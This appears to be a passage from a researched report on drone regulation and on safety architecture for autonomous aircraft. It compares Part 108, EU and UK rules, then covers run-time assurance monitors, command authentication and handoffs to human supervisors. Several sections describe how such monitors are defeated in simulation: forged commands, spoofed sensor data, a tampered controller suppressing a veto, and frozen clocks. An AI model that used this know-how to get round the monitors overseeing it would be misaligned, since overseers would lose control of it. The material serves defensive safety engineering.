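AirData states that the rule requires operators to maintain a "flight data collection system", which could fill some of these gaps. Neither the FAA's fact sheet nor its privacy assessment mentions this requirement, and AirData sells products that would meet it. If the final rule includes it, how useful the records are for explaining a decision will depend on whether the system must record sensor inputs and mode changes or only positions.

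Data services face a stricter requirement. Their messages would need authentication and "non-repudiation", meaning a sender could not later deny sending them. If a service told a drone to descend and the drone hit something, investigators could at least trace the instruction to its sender. The FAA's summaries describe no equivalent for decisions a drone makes on board.

The reporting duties are more useful than the flight records. Operators would have to report to the FAA any unplanned or precautionary landing, loss of control or communication, malfunction that takes a drone into an unauthorised area, failure of a data service, or operation that causes more than $500 of property damage. All the Amazon crashes in service would probably have qualified, as would the contingent landing in Waco, which the NTSB declined to investigate.

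Operators would also report each drone's total flight hours. Combined with the event reports, these would give the FAA a count of incidents and a measure of how much each company flies, which nobody has published together for Amazon, Wing and Zipline. The public would benefit only if the FAA released the figures. Operators could still leave out cases where a coordinator notices a false reading, corrects it with a command and lets the drone finish its delivery, because nothing on the FAA's list would clearly apply. Such cases are the best evidence that human intervention works, and crash reports miss them too.

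### The dispute over manual control

Industry groups and many operators told the FAA that its proposal would in effect rule out direct control by a pilot. According to DLA Piper, they argued that this would remove a safety backstop and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. A pilot inspecting a bridge support up close, for example, needs finer control than commands to hold, return or land. Drone U's *Part 108* recommends that pilots or supervisors keep a manual override for degraded conditions. A proposal in DroneXL (2025) goes further and would create a simple, low-risk route in which the only required role is the remote pilot in command, who could keep using aircraft already flown under Part 107.

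Many of these critics have money at stake. Drone U trains drone pilots, and service companies would have to replace aircraft and perhaps drop some of the skills they sell. Delivery companies have the opposite interest, since one coordinator for twenty drones costs far less than twenty pilots. Drone U's advice does not simply follow its interest, since it also recommends that the FAA approve organisations and set credentials for each role instead of requiring a certificate from every pilot.

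The FAA reasons that safety in these operations depends more on technology than on human intervention. The drone would have to avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position, the data services would keep drones apart, and the coordinator would step in only when necessary. A columnist in Commercial UAV News goes further than the FAA, arguing that the airspace cannot absorb thousands of small drones without systems that make decisions on the spot. This argument is convincing on numbers alone, because nobody can steer twenty aircraft by hand.

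The crash record gives the critics limited support. Their strongest example is Boeing's drifting cargo aircraft, because its pilot could only choose among the automatic responses and none of them could bring it back. A pilot with direct control might have turned it into the wind earlier, although the vibration in its navigation system would have made that difficult. Manual control would not have helped the Amazon drones that lost all power at Pendleton, or the Matternet drone in May 2019, whose supervisor could not see that it was vibrating.

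Drone U's narrower proposal is more attractive, but degraded conditions often include a weak link or a wrong position, and a pilot beyond sight needs a reliable link and an accurate position. A manual override is most valuable when the automation has failed but the information reaching the ground is still good. This happens, for example, when planning software sends a healthy drone with a working camera towards an obstacle. Such cases are a reason to let operators keep manual control where they can show that it helps, but not to require it on every aircraft.

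Faulty automation caused several of the same crashes, which is also a reason not to take the FAA's premise for granted. AVweb mentions a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, that found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. The technology has to work in both areas if safety is to depend on it.

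A separate objection is that Part 108 would remove the accountable pilot. A pilot certificate lets the FAA test a person in advance and suspend their privileges afterwards. Under Part 108, the FAA would instead rely mainly on its control over the operator's permit or certificate. The operator is the better target for most of the crashes so far, because they were caused by software, sensors and procedures that no individual pilot controlled. But a company can spread a bad decision across so many people that nobody feels obliged to stop it. Naming an operations supervisor addresses this only if that person has the authority to ground the fleet and the information to decide when to do so.

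Small operators may care more about what happens to their existing flights than about either argument. DLA Piper reports that the proposal would end new BVLOS waivers under Part 107 and offers no clear way for current holders to move to the new rules. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) describes another route that has opened since, through an April 2026 FAA notice on a power to waive any regulation for certain drone flights. Favoured cases include limited tests, new uses and infrequent work of high social value, such as disaster relief. A fire service that wants to fly manually might qualify, but a company that inspects power lines every week would find it harder.

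### Who has to give way

The proposal would also change who is responsible for avoiding a collision. Drones would have to yield to all crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B. In some circumstances, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position by ADS-B or another approved device would have to yield to drones. Exceptions would apply near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

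The FAA received over 3,000 comments on the proposal as a whole, according to DLA Piper, and later asked for more on subjects including right of way. Daleo reported for FLYING that pilots' groups, including the Air Line Pilots Association and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, fear the rule would raise the risk to crewed aircraft. Their members would share the airspace with the drones, and some would have to buy new equipment to keep their right of way.

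Their objection is strong on whether pilots can detect drones. According to DLA Piper, the proposal forbids drones to transmit ADS-B, so a crewed aircraft's ADS-B receiver would not show them. The pilot of an old crop-spraying aircraft could have a legal duty to avoid a small drone that is hard to see and appears on no cockpit display. Part 108 would require drones to carry lights and broadcast an identity signal, but neither is a good substitute for a traffic display at flying speed. The drone may be more likely to detect the aircraft than the pilot is to see the drone, in which case the duty would fall on the wrong party.

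### Europe and Britain scale the evidence to the risk

EU law keeps the remote pilot but defines the role broadly. A remote pilot either flies the aircraft manually or, in automatic flight, monitors its course and remains able to change it at any time. The pilot therefore doesn't have to steer directly, just as an American coordinator wouldn't. If nobody can intervene and the operation is legally autonomous, the operator must assign the pilot's responsibilities and tasks for every phase of the flight.

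The operator must first justify the flight with the risk assessment that Article 11 requires. The usual method is SORA, the specific operations risk assessment, which an international group of aviation authorities developed. EASA publishes it as one acceptable method, so an operator may propose another. The operator rates the danger to people on the ground, which depends mainly on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the chance of meeting another aircraft. Together the two ratings give a level from I to VI.

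The level determines how much proof the operator needs. SORA lists safety objectives for matters such as training, maintenance and the control link. For a low-risk flight, the operator may be able to declare that it meets an objective. As the risk rises, the operator must produce supporting evidence, and for the most demanding cases a competent third party must check it. The national aviation authority then evaluates the assessment and, if satisfied, issues an authorisation with conditions.

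SORA addresses one of the main complaints about Part 108. Drone companies told the FAA that population density is a poor measure of risk at a fenced mine or building site, where few outsiders can be under the drone. Under SORA, an operator can claim credit for controlling access to the ground below or fitting a parachute, if the evidence is good enough. But a government official has to judge that evidence. The Drone Service Providers Alliance and others raised the same objection to the FAA's plan to approve every operating area, which they said "effectively becomes another waiver system".

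European operators must keep records of their flights, including unusual technical or operational events, for at least three years. These basic records are no more likely than those under the American proposal to show why a drone made a decision. But an authorisation can require further data, so a national authority could make detailed decision logs a condition of flying, with no need for a new law.

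The EU's reporting law requires more explanation. Organisations have 72 hours to report an occurrence covered by the mandatory scheme. If they identify an actual or potential safety risk, they must send the authority preliminary analysis results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. An operator that logged only positions would struggle to produce a useful analysis of a software fault.

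The UK kept the EU drone regulation when it left the bloc and has since amended it. The Civil Aviation Authority introduced its own version of SORA in April 2025. The British and European systems are still similar enough that an operator could reuse much of its evidence, but it needs a separate authorisation under each.

### International standards and AI law

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, has written standards for remotely piloted aircraft that became applicable in November 2026. They apply mainly to large, certified aircraft that cross borders under instrument flight rules, and require a licensed remote pilot in command. A domestic parcel drone at 200 feet is outside their main scope. The standards could still matter to an American operator that wants to fly larger aircraft abroad, because a flight coordinator without a pilot's licence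 would not meet them.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not directly fill the gap in drones' flight records. It requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and to be designed so that people can oversee and stop them, but it leaves unmanned aircraft largely to aviation law. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The requirements on logging and human oversight can therefore apply to drones only through new aviation rules. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months, but this duty is in another part of the Act and is not among the requirements the Commission must take into account.

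EASA has begun to prepare such rules. In November 2025 it published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and asked for comments. The proposal covers AI that assists a person and AI that works in a team with a person. EASA has yet to propose detailed specifications for its third category, more advanced automation that acts largely by itself. A drone that chooses its own emergency landing site while its supervisor watches nineteen others may well belong in that category.

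Even complete AI rules would not cover some of the software that has caused drone crashes. The Act defines AI by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Aurora's prototype crashed because vibration crossed a fixed threshold set by engineers. That logic would probably not count as AI, so a logging duty limited to AI would not have covered the decision that caused the crash.

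| Jurisdiction | Who may intervene | What the operator records | What the operator reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Part 107 (in force) | The certificated remote pilot in command | No general flight log, though a waiver can require one | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to other property, within 10 days |
| US, Part 108 (proposed) | The flight coordinator, who needs no pilot's certificate. The operations supervisor has overall responsibility | Flight path, times, purpose, aircraft and assigned staff; mechanical problems, maintenance and training | Unplanned landings, loss of control or link, some malfunctions, data service failures, security breaches, damage above $500, and flight hours |
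| EU | The remote pilot. In autonomous operation nobody can, and the operator allocates the pilot's tasks | Flights and unusual events, maintenance and training, plus any data the authorisation requires | Occurrences under the mandatory scheme within 72 hours, with later analysis where there is a safety risk |
| UK | The remote pilot, under rules derived from the EU's | Broadly the EU list, plus any data the authorisation requires | Occurrences to the Civil Aviation Authority within 72 hours; accidents and serious incidents also to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch |

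## Who may overrule whom, and how does a safety monitor take control?

The rules establish who is responsible for a flight, but they don't settle what a drone should do when it gets conflicting commands in the same second. Suppose one of the twenty delivery drones is near the edge of its permitted area when a helicopter approaches. The mission planner's route continues straight ahead. The detect-and-avoid system calls for a turn that would cross the edge, while the boundary monitor, the safety monitor that enforces the geofence, calls for a turn the other way. The supervisor has just sent a command to return home.

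The drone can follow only one of these commands, so its designers have to decide before takeoff which takes priority. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard usually known as F3269, requires exactly one function to supply the output at any time. If several monitors could disagree, an arbitrator must choose between their recommendations, and if several backups are available, the monitor needs a scheme for ranking them. The standard mentions choosing the backup with the lowest risk but leaves the ranking to the designer. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, say in their account of it, *ASTM F3269*, that arbitration between monitors still needs more research.

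### An order of precedence

The table proposes one workable order for the hypothetical fleet. This order is not a legal requirement. It assumes an inner boundary at the edge of the flight geography and an outer one at the edge of the contingency volume.

| Functions in conflict | Which prevails | For how long | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planner and traffic service | The traffic service, if it reports a conflict with another flight | Until the conflict is resolved | The planner submits a new route and the service accepts it |
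| Mission planner and remote supervisor | The supervisor | Until the supervisor releases the drone | The supervisor sends "resume" and the planner rechecks its route |
| Mission planner and detect-and-avoid | Detect-and-avoid | Until the other aircraft is clear | Automatically, on a rechecked route |
| Mission planner and boundary monitor | The boundary monitor | Until the drone is inside the inner boundary by a set margin | Automatically the first time, and only with the supervisor's consent after a repeat |
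| Traffic service and remote supervisor | The supervisor for an emergency hold, return or landing; otherwise the service | Until the emergency ends | The service accepts a plan for the rest of the flight |
| Traffic service and detect-and-avoid | Detect-and-avoid | Until the other aircraft is clear | The drone reports its deviation and receives a revised plan |
| Traffic service and boundary monitor | The boundary monitor | While the service's instruction leads across the boundary | The service sends an instruction that stays inside |
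| Remote supervisor and detect-and-avoid | Detect-and-avoid, though the supervisor may choose another manoeuvre that also keeps clear | Until the other aircraft is clear | The supervisor's last command resumes if it has not expired |
| Remote supervisor and boundary monitor | The boundary monitor | While the supervisor's command leads across the boundary | The supervisor commands a course that stays inside |
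| Detect-and-avoid and boundary monitor | Detect-and-avoid at the inner boundary, the boundary monitor at the outer one | Until the other aircraft is clear, or the drone must turn to stay inside the outer boundary | The boundary monitor brings the drone back inside, then the planner resumes |
| Boundary monitor and flight termination | The boundary monitor while recovery is still possible, then termination | Termination is final | On the ground, after an inspection |
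| Remote supervisor and flight termination | Termination. The supervisor may trigger it but not cancel it | Termination is final | On the ground, after an inspection |
| Flight termination and the planner, traffic service or detect-and-avoid | Termination | Termination is final | On the ground, after an inspection |

In the helicopter example, the drone would make the avoiding turn and cross the inner boundary, because the helicopter has people on board and the contingency volume exists for such cases. If the turn would also take the drone across the outer boundary, it would have to descend or land instead. An operator could argue for letting the drone cross the outer boundary where the ground beyond is empty, but its safety case would then have to cover that ground too. The drone should give way even where the proposed American rules would require the other aircraft to yield, since the other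 pilot may never see the drone.

The traffic service ranks low because it can keep delivery routes apart but may know nothing about the helicopter.

The drone is always in one authority mode, which identifies whose commands reach the flight controls. The modes would be planned flight, supervisor command, avoidance, boundary recovery and termination. The supervisor's screen should show the current mode and the reason for the last change. Otherwise, a supervisor who sends "return" and sees the drone turn the wrong way cannot tell whether it is avoiding a helicopter or never received the command.

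### Which commands should the drone accept?

The order of precedence does not work if an outsider can pose as the supervisor. Command authentication checks that a message comes from an authorised sender and that nobody has altered it on the way. The sender usually attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the drone rejects any message whose code does not match.

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small military drone swarm guarding a coast. The swarm ran the same autopilot software that flies real drones, but its internal messages were not authenticated. When the researchers injected a forged mission that sent a drone towards a building, the coordination software accepted it every time. A separate safety board, which used only the drone's own sensors, stopped the drone about 6 metres from the building in every run.

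A command with a valid code can still be unsafe to obey. An attacker could record a genuine "resume" and replay it an hour later, or a delayed "resume" could arrive after a newer "hold". Each command therefore also needs a sequence number, an expiry time and the identity of the aircraft it is meant for. The drone can then discard anything old, repeated or addressed to another aircraft.

Two authorised people can also disagree, for example when one supervisor hands a drone to another at the end of a shift. The simplest rule is that only one supervisor commands each drone at a time, and a handoff is complete only when the new supervisor has accepted it and the drone has confirmed it. A fleet manager might still have the power to stop launches, but should not be able to redirect a drone while someone else is commanding it.

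Software can create conflicts by duplicating genuine commands. In an early version of the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, the system reissued the same mission with a new identifier whenever it reconfirmed the target. The software treated each copy as a new mission and assigned it to the nearest drone, so two drones set off for the same point and collided. The researchers fixed this by assigning each target only once. A delivery fleet needs the same protection so that a repeated order does not send two drones to the same garden.

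Authentication also fails to catch a command based on false information. When the researchers fed the simulated swarm forged sensor readings, in every run it confirmed a threat that did not exist, and only the supervisor's refusal prevented a mission. The supervisor's approval applied to one target and lasted 15 seconds. An approval given 20 seconds after the threat was confirmed did not lead to a mission, because the evidence for the threat had expired. A supervisor's approval of an alternative landing site should likewise lapse once the picture of the site is out of date.

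### A simple controller that guards a complex one

Run-time assurance uses a safety monitor and a trusted backup controller to keep an unproven controller safe in flight. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Lui Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. In Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, and a simpler one that engineers can check thoroughly takes over when the complex one misbehaves.

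ASTM published its first standard on the method in 2017. In the 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as active, control passes from one controller to the other as follows:

1. An input manager checks the data. It rejects a compass heading of 400 degrees, for example, and tests whether different measurements fit together.
2. The untrusted controller proposes a command. ASTM calls this controller the complex function, and it can be any software or hardware that has not been through accepted aviation design checks.
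3. The safety monitor compares the command, the aircraft's behaviour or both with a trigger threshold. The threshold lies inside the bounds that the aircraft must never leave.
4. If the aircraft passes the threshold, the monitor selects a backup, called a recovery function, and the switch connects it to the controls. The switch takes instructions only from the monitor.
5. The backup keeps the aircraft within its bounds and, if possible, brings it back inside the threshold. The monitor may then return control to the complex function.

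The last step can go wrong if the drone keeps crossing the threshold, because control then switches rapidly back and forth. Engineers call this chattering, and a common remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. For instance, the simulated safety boards blocked commands when an obstacle was closer than 10 metres and released the drone only beyond 12 metres.

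A stricter design checks for an escape route before it accepts each command. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the safety controller simulates the aircraft's future motion and stores a sequence of commands that would return the aircraft to a region where the backup is known to work. If it can't find a new sequence, it flies the stored one and then permanently hands control to the backup. The basic proof assumes the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts, which a gust of wind can prevent, but a separate version of the method handles uncertain motion.

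The method works only under conditions that both the monitor and the backup can handle. ASTM defines this coverage with sets. If B₁, B₂ and so on are the conditions in which each backup has been shown to work, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor has, then

coverage = (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

The monitoring on Boeing's cargo prototype in Texas worked, but its two milder fallbacks did not work in a strong crosswind. Under ASTM's rules, the aircraft should not have been flying in that wind unless Boeing could show that cutting the power was an adequate backup by itself.

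ASTM says that designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller. Run-time assurance appeals to operators because they may be able to update the complex software without repeating the whole approval, provided the monitor and backup still cover everything that software can do. This would suit a company that changes its planning software every month. But the Pendleton update would still have needed scrutiny if a monitor had relied on the lidar whose behaviour the update changed.

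The monitor, switch and backup also have to be more trustworthy than the software they restrain. Nagarajan and colleagues say that these parts need the level of assurance that the complex function's job would otherwise require. That is feasible for a boundary monitor, which compares a position with a line on a map, but much harder for detect-and-avoid. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that a monitor which has to make decisions under uncertainty may itself need complex software, possibly AI, and may then be at least as hard to assure as the function it guards.

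Even a good safety monitor can fail if the software it oversees is also responsible for applying its veto. Borghoff and colleagues tampered with the software that passed commands to a simulated drone's autopilot so that the drone flew at a building. When this software was also responsible for applying the safety board's veto, it did not apply it, and the drone hit the building at nearly 5 m/s in all ten runs. When a separate gate blocked any command the board had not approved, the drone stopped short of the building in all ten runs. Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the collision rate with the gate extends up to 27.8%. The gate also ran on the same computer as everything else, so the experiment did not test whether it would survive a failure of that computer.

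A well-placed switch still depends on the monitor noticing the problem. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated robots whose permissions and safety checks sat in a layer outside the AI agent. When conditions drifted during a task, the layer cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. That is a large improvement, but a 22.2% failure rate is far too high for a drone's last line of defence.

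### Sixty metres or two hundred and ten

A monitor that detects every problem is still useless if the backup no longer has room to work. Let v be the drone's speed over the ground towards the boundary, a its braking deceleration, and τ the delay before it starts to brake. It covers vτ metres during the delay and v²/2a while braking, so the switch must act once the distance d to the boundary satisfies

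d ≤ vτ + v²/2a.

A drone flying at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay travels 10 metres during the delay and 50 while braking, 60 in total. If a person takes 8 seconds to notice the problem, choose a response and send a command, the drone travels 160 metres before braking and 210 in total. On a site 400 metres across, a drone crossing from one edge at this speed could travel 340 metres before software had to stop it, but only 190 before the software had to alert a person.

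The delay includes everything from the sensor's measurement to the motors' response, and ASTM requires designers to quantify it. With a 5 m/s tailwind, the same drone approaches the boundary at 25 m/s and needs about 91 metres to stop, even if it can brake just as hard.

The simulated drone that flew at the building provides a rough check on these figures. It was moving at 5 m/s when it came within 10 metres, the veto took effect in about 0.095 seconds, and the drone stopped 5.9 metres from the wall. This implies braking of about 3.4 m/s², close to the assumed 4 m/s². With the same braking and delay, a drone at 20 m/s would need about 60 metres to stop, so a 10-metre threshold that works at low speed would be far too short at cruising speed. The safety board's original threshold was 1.5 metres, but the researchers raised it because the drone could not have stopped in time even at 5 m/s.

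The formula doesn't apply to a drone that relies on wings for lift, because it can't stop in mid-air. It has to turn, and the radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 20 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is about 71 metres. The designer must add the distance covered during the delay and while the aircraft rolls into the turn.

### Changing a command as little as possible

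Switching to full braking is safe, but a supervisor inspecting a power line beside the boundary would keep losing control of the drone, even if most commands were harmless. A control barrier function lets software limit only the dangerous part of a command.

The designer chooses a function h that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. At every moment the software requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

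where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but as it approaches zero the permitted rate of shrinkage also approaches zero. An aircraft that starts inside the limit and obeys the inequality never crosses it. If the desired command satisfies the inequality, the software leaves it alone. Otherwise, it typically solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest command that does.

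In the simplest case, h is the distance to the boundary, and the inequality limits the drone's speed towards the boundary to α times that distance. With α at 0.2 per second, the drone may approach at up to 20 m/s from 100 metres away, 10 m/s from 50 metres, and 2 m/s from 10 metres. It can fly along the boundary at any speed. Ignoring delays, a drone approaching at 20 m/s must start to slow down at 100 metres, but never has to brake harder than 4 m/s². A switch to full braking at that rate could wait until 50 metres. An h that includes the braking distance would allow full speed for longer.

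In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report flight tests of a related method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. They believe this is the first use of a control strategy based on barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. In September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 test points over five flights and tried to break the limits set by the Guardrails software.

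Guardrails repeatedly simulated a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculated the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then blended the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β determines how sharply the software steps in. λ is close to zero far from a limit, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. The blending in Guardrails needs much less computation than a standard barrier filter, but it does not search for the smallest possible change as that filter does.

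The software had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet (about 5,700 and 6,900 metres), behind a geofence, and keep the load on the aircraft and pilot between 0.2 and 4 g. Some tests combined all three kinds of limit. In one geofence test, the pilot rolled hard towards the forbidden area for about 25 seconds, but the jet stayed parallel to the boundary. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot kept some control throughout.

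Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the jet exceeded its load limits by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complex way than the model assumed. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup software. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the software more authority, but chose to preserve the pilot's. Even if the tests were independent and equally hard, 14 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. Singletary also runs a company that sells safety technology for robots, which is a reason to want tests by an outside team.

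The tests are good evidence that software can restrain a pilot smoothly on a fast aircraft, but weaker evidence about a delivery drone flying beyond its operator's sight. The model left out wind, which can be a large fraction of a small drone's speed. The limits were fixed numbers and lines on a map, whereas a drone may have to detect a crane or a cable with its own sensors. The test aircraft also had a pilot on board who could take over, and who ended one test that way. A winged drone could use a level turn as its backup, but a multirotor would usually do better to stop.

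Earlier tests on quadrotors are closer to the delivery case. Singletary and colleagues describe a quadrotor that stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a vertical geofence. These tests also used a known boundary, so they are much better evidence that such software can enforce a geofence than that it can avoid obstacles.

### When the monitor has the same faulty sensor

Every calculation so far assumes that the monitor has the aircraft's correct position. If the satellite position is wrong by 50 metres, the drone may be only 10 metres from the boundary when the monitor triggers at a reported 60 metres. The drone then brakes as planned and stops 50 metres outside. The monitor's software works correctly but fails to keep the drone inside the boundary, because it uses the same faulty position as the controller.

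The same weakness would make a landing check fail. If a monitor at Pendleton had used the faulty lidar to confirm that each drone was on the ground, it would have allowed both shutdowns.

Sharing sensors between the controller and the safety monitor can undo most of the monitor's benefit. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours, and an independent monitor misses one such error in 1,000. An error would then get past both about once in a million hours. But if one in ten of the controller's errors comes from a sensor fault that also causes the monitor to miss the error, errors will get past both about once in 10,000 hours. Better monitoring software would hardly change that figure, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared sensor.

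A second satellite receiver helps if the first one breaks, but not if someone is jamming the signals. The monitor needs a source that fails for different reasons, such as motion sensors, a camera that tracks the ground, or a barometer for height. ASTM's input manager can catch a sudden 50-metre jump in position by comparing it with the measured motion, but a slow drift is much harder to catch.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* describes a related mistake: placing the monitor and its data processing inside the untrusted part of the system. Designers must then either assure all the software in that part to the monitor's standard or accept a monitor no more reliable than the software it watches.

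A shared clock can cause similar problems. Borghoff and colleagues set their safety board to reject sensor readings more than 5 seconds old. When they froze the board's clock and stopped the sensors, the old readings never appeared to age, and the board accepted them in all ten runs. In another test, they held the clock at zero, and the board blocked every command even though the sensors were healthy. An independent timer on the board would prevent both failures.

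The monitor can also have a blind spot. The two simulated drones that collided over one target both had working safety boards, but their distance sensors pointed only straight ahead, and each drone approached from outside the other's narrow beam.

### Should a person have the last word?

A person who can overrule a safety monitor is the obvious safeguard if the monitor is wrong. Developers seem to favour involving people over restraining them. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey on how autonomous systems handle violations and errors. The 34 respondents could choose several answers. Notifying a human operator was the most common at 30%, followed by handing control to the operator at 20%. Taking control away from the operator accounted for 3%.

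The survey is weak evidence about today's delivery drones. The researchers collected the answers in 2019, and 40% of respondents to the wider survey worked in the space industry, compared with 16% in aviation. People could choose more than one answer, but the percentages for the answers add up to roughly 100, so they are probably shares of all the choices made rather than of respondents. Many of the systems were fully autonomous and may have had no person in control. Still, if notifying a person is the main response to a boundary violation, the drone needs the 210-metre margin.

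In the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force already uses, the monitor and the pilot can each overrule the other. If a crash into the ground is imminent, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In an appendix, ASTM treats the pilot as the unassured function, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. Yet the requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) let the pilot interrupt a recovery and turn the system off.

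This arrangement makes sense in a fighter. An unconscious pilot can't reach the off switch, and an alert one can look outside and see that the warning is false. A remote supervisor is more likely to be overloaded or misinformed than unconscious, and can still use the switch in either state. The supervisor also often relies on the same reported position as the monitor, so may have no independent evidence that the monitor is wrong. If the switch works over the control link, anyone who steals the supervisor's credentials could also turn off the monitor.

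The F-16 system must also not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which is reasonable when a pilot is already flying. A drone beyond visual line of sight has nobody ready to take over, so the loss of a sensor that its monitor needs should itself trigger a contingency action.

The best argument for an override is that designers cannot foresee everything. Someone at a delivery address might phone to say that children have run under the drone, or a false radar track might hold the drone in place until its battery runs low. A supervisor should be able to order the drone to climb away in the first case, and to land or take another route in the second. Neither response requires disabling the boundary monitor or detect-and-avoid in flight, so the supervisor needs a good choice of safe actions more than an off switch. If the boundary itself is wrong, the operator can correct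 it on the ground, where a second person can check the change.

Flight termination is the hardest case, because a false alarm destroys a drone that could still fly. A supervisor with a veto might in principle have saved the Matternet drone that shut itself down in January 2019. But a veto works only if the drone waits for an answer. If an operator gives its supervisor 8 seconds to cancel a termination at the boundary, a drone flying at 20 m/s travels another 160 metres in that time, and the operator must keep that ground clear of people too. It would usually be better to require two independent sensors to agree before the motors stop.

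## When should the aircraft pass a decision to a person?

A safety monitor can stop a drone at a boundary, but many decisions involve no clear limit. A delivery drone hovering over a garden may be inside its permitted area and still have to tell whether the dark shape on the lawn is a tarpaulin or a sleeping dog. It can lower the package, fly home with it, or ask the remote supervisor. Asking is worthwhile only if the supervisor is likely to make a better decision than the software and can answer in time.

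### Noise, unfamiliar conditions and unclear instructions

Some of a drone's uncertainty comes from noisy measurements. Wind shakes the camera, rain blurs the picture, and satellite position readings drift by a few metres. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin et al., 2025) calls this aleatoric uncertainty. If the errors are independent, averaging four readings halves the typical error. A supervisor who receives the same blurred picture has little extra information, so the drone should take more readings before passing the decision to a person.

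Unfamiliar conditions are a different problem, which Khatiri and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a drone's vision software was trained to recognise lawns from summer photographs, and the drone arrives over a snow-covered pond. Ten more pictures of the pond won't help, because the gap is in the software's training. A person might recognise the pond at once, which makes this the best case for a handoff, but it is also the case in which software is worst at detecting that a handoff is needed.

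The drone can also have an accurate picture of its surroundings but no instruction that covers them. If there is a children's party in the garden, sensor data can't determine whether the drone should lower the package in a far corner, wait, or take the package back. The operator can write rules, such as a minimum distance from people, for the common cases and leave the rest to the supervisor.

A single low confidence score isn't enough to tell which of these problems the drone has. If the software's answer changes from one picture to the next, noise is a likely cause. If the answer is steady but the picture is unlike anything in the training data, the conditions are probably unfamiliar. Doubt about the mission may not lower the score, so the operator has to list in advance the situations in which the drone must ask a person.

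### Why a confident score can be wrong

Confidence scores are useful for handoffs only if they match how often the software is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, gives the standard example of a calibrated detector, whose predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Engineers sort the predictions into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers:

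ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If software gives 100 answers with a score of 0.9 and gets 70 right, the error is 0.2. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out that the result can depend on how the engineers draw the bins.

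A common fix is temperature scaling. The software divides its raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities, and engineers choose the T that works best on a set of test images. A T above 1 lowers the confidence in the top answer but doesn't change which answer that is. The test images usually resemble the training images, so the fix may not hold over the snow-covered pond. A typical classifier also divides a total probability of 1 among only the categories it was trained on, so if "pond" isn't one of them, "lawn" may get nearly all of it.

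Calibration errors can be large. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors for road vehicles. DETR's calibration error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, so its confidence scores were poor even in good conditions. Detectors from the YOLO family kept a low calibration error in all the weather tested, so the choice of detector matters a great deal. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors above 55% for uncorrected models trained on ordinary images and then used to classify sketches, a more extreme change than most drones will meet. The paper's proposed correction often brought the error below 15%.

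Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including the classification of medical and wildlife images, and tested them under realistic changes such as a new location or scanner. Combining several models improved calibration under these changes, as did starting from a large pretrained model. For single models, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated images to the calibration set. But better calibration in unfamiliar conditions often came with worse calibration in familiar ones. A delivery company might accept this, since a few extra questions to the operator on ordinary days do less harm than a confident mistake in snow. Running several models at once is harder to justify on a small drone with limited computing power.

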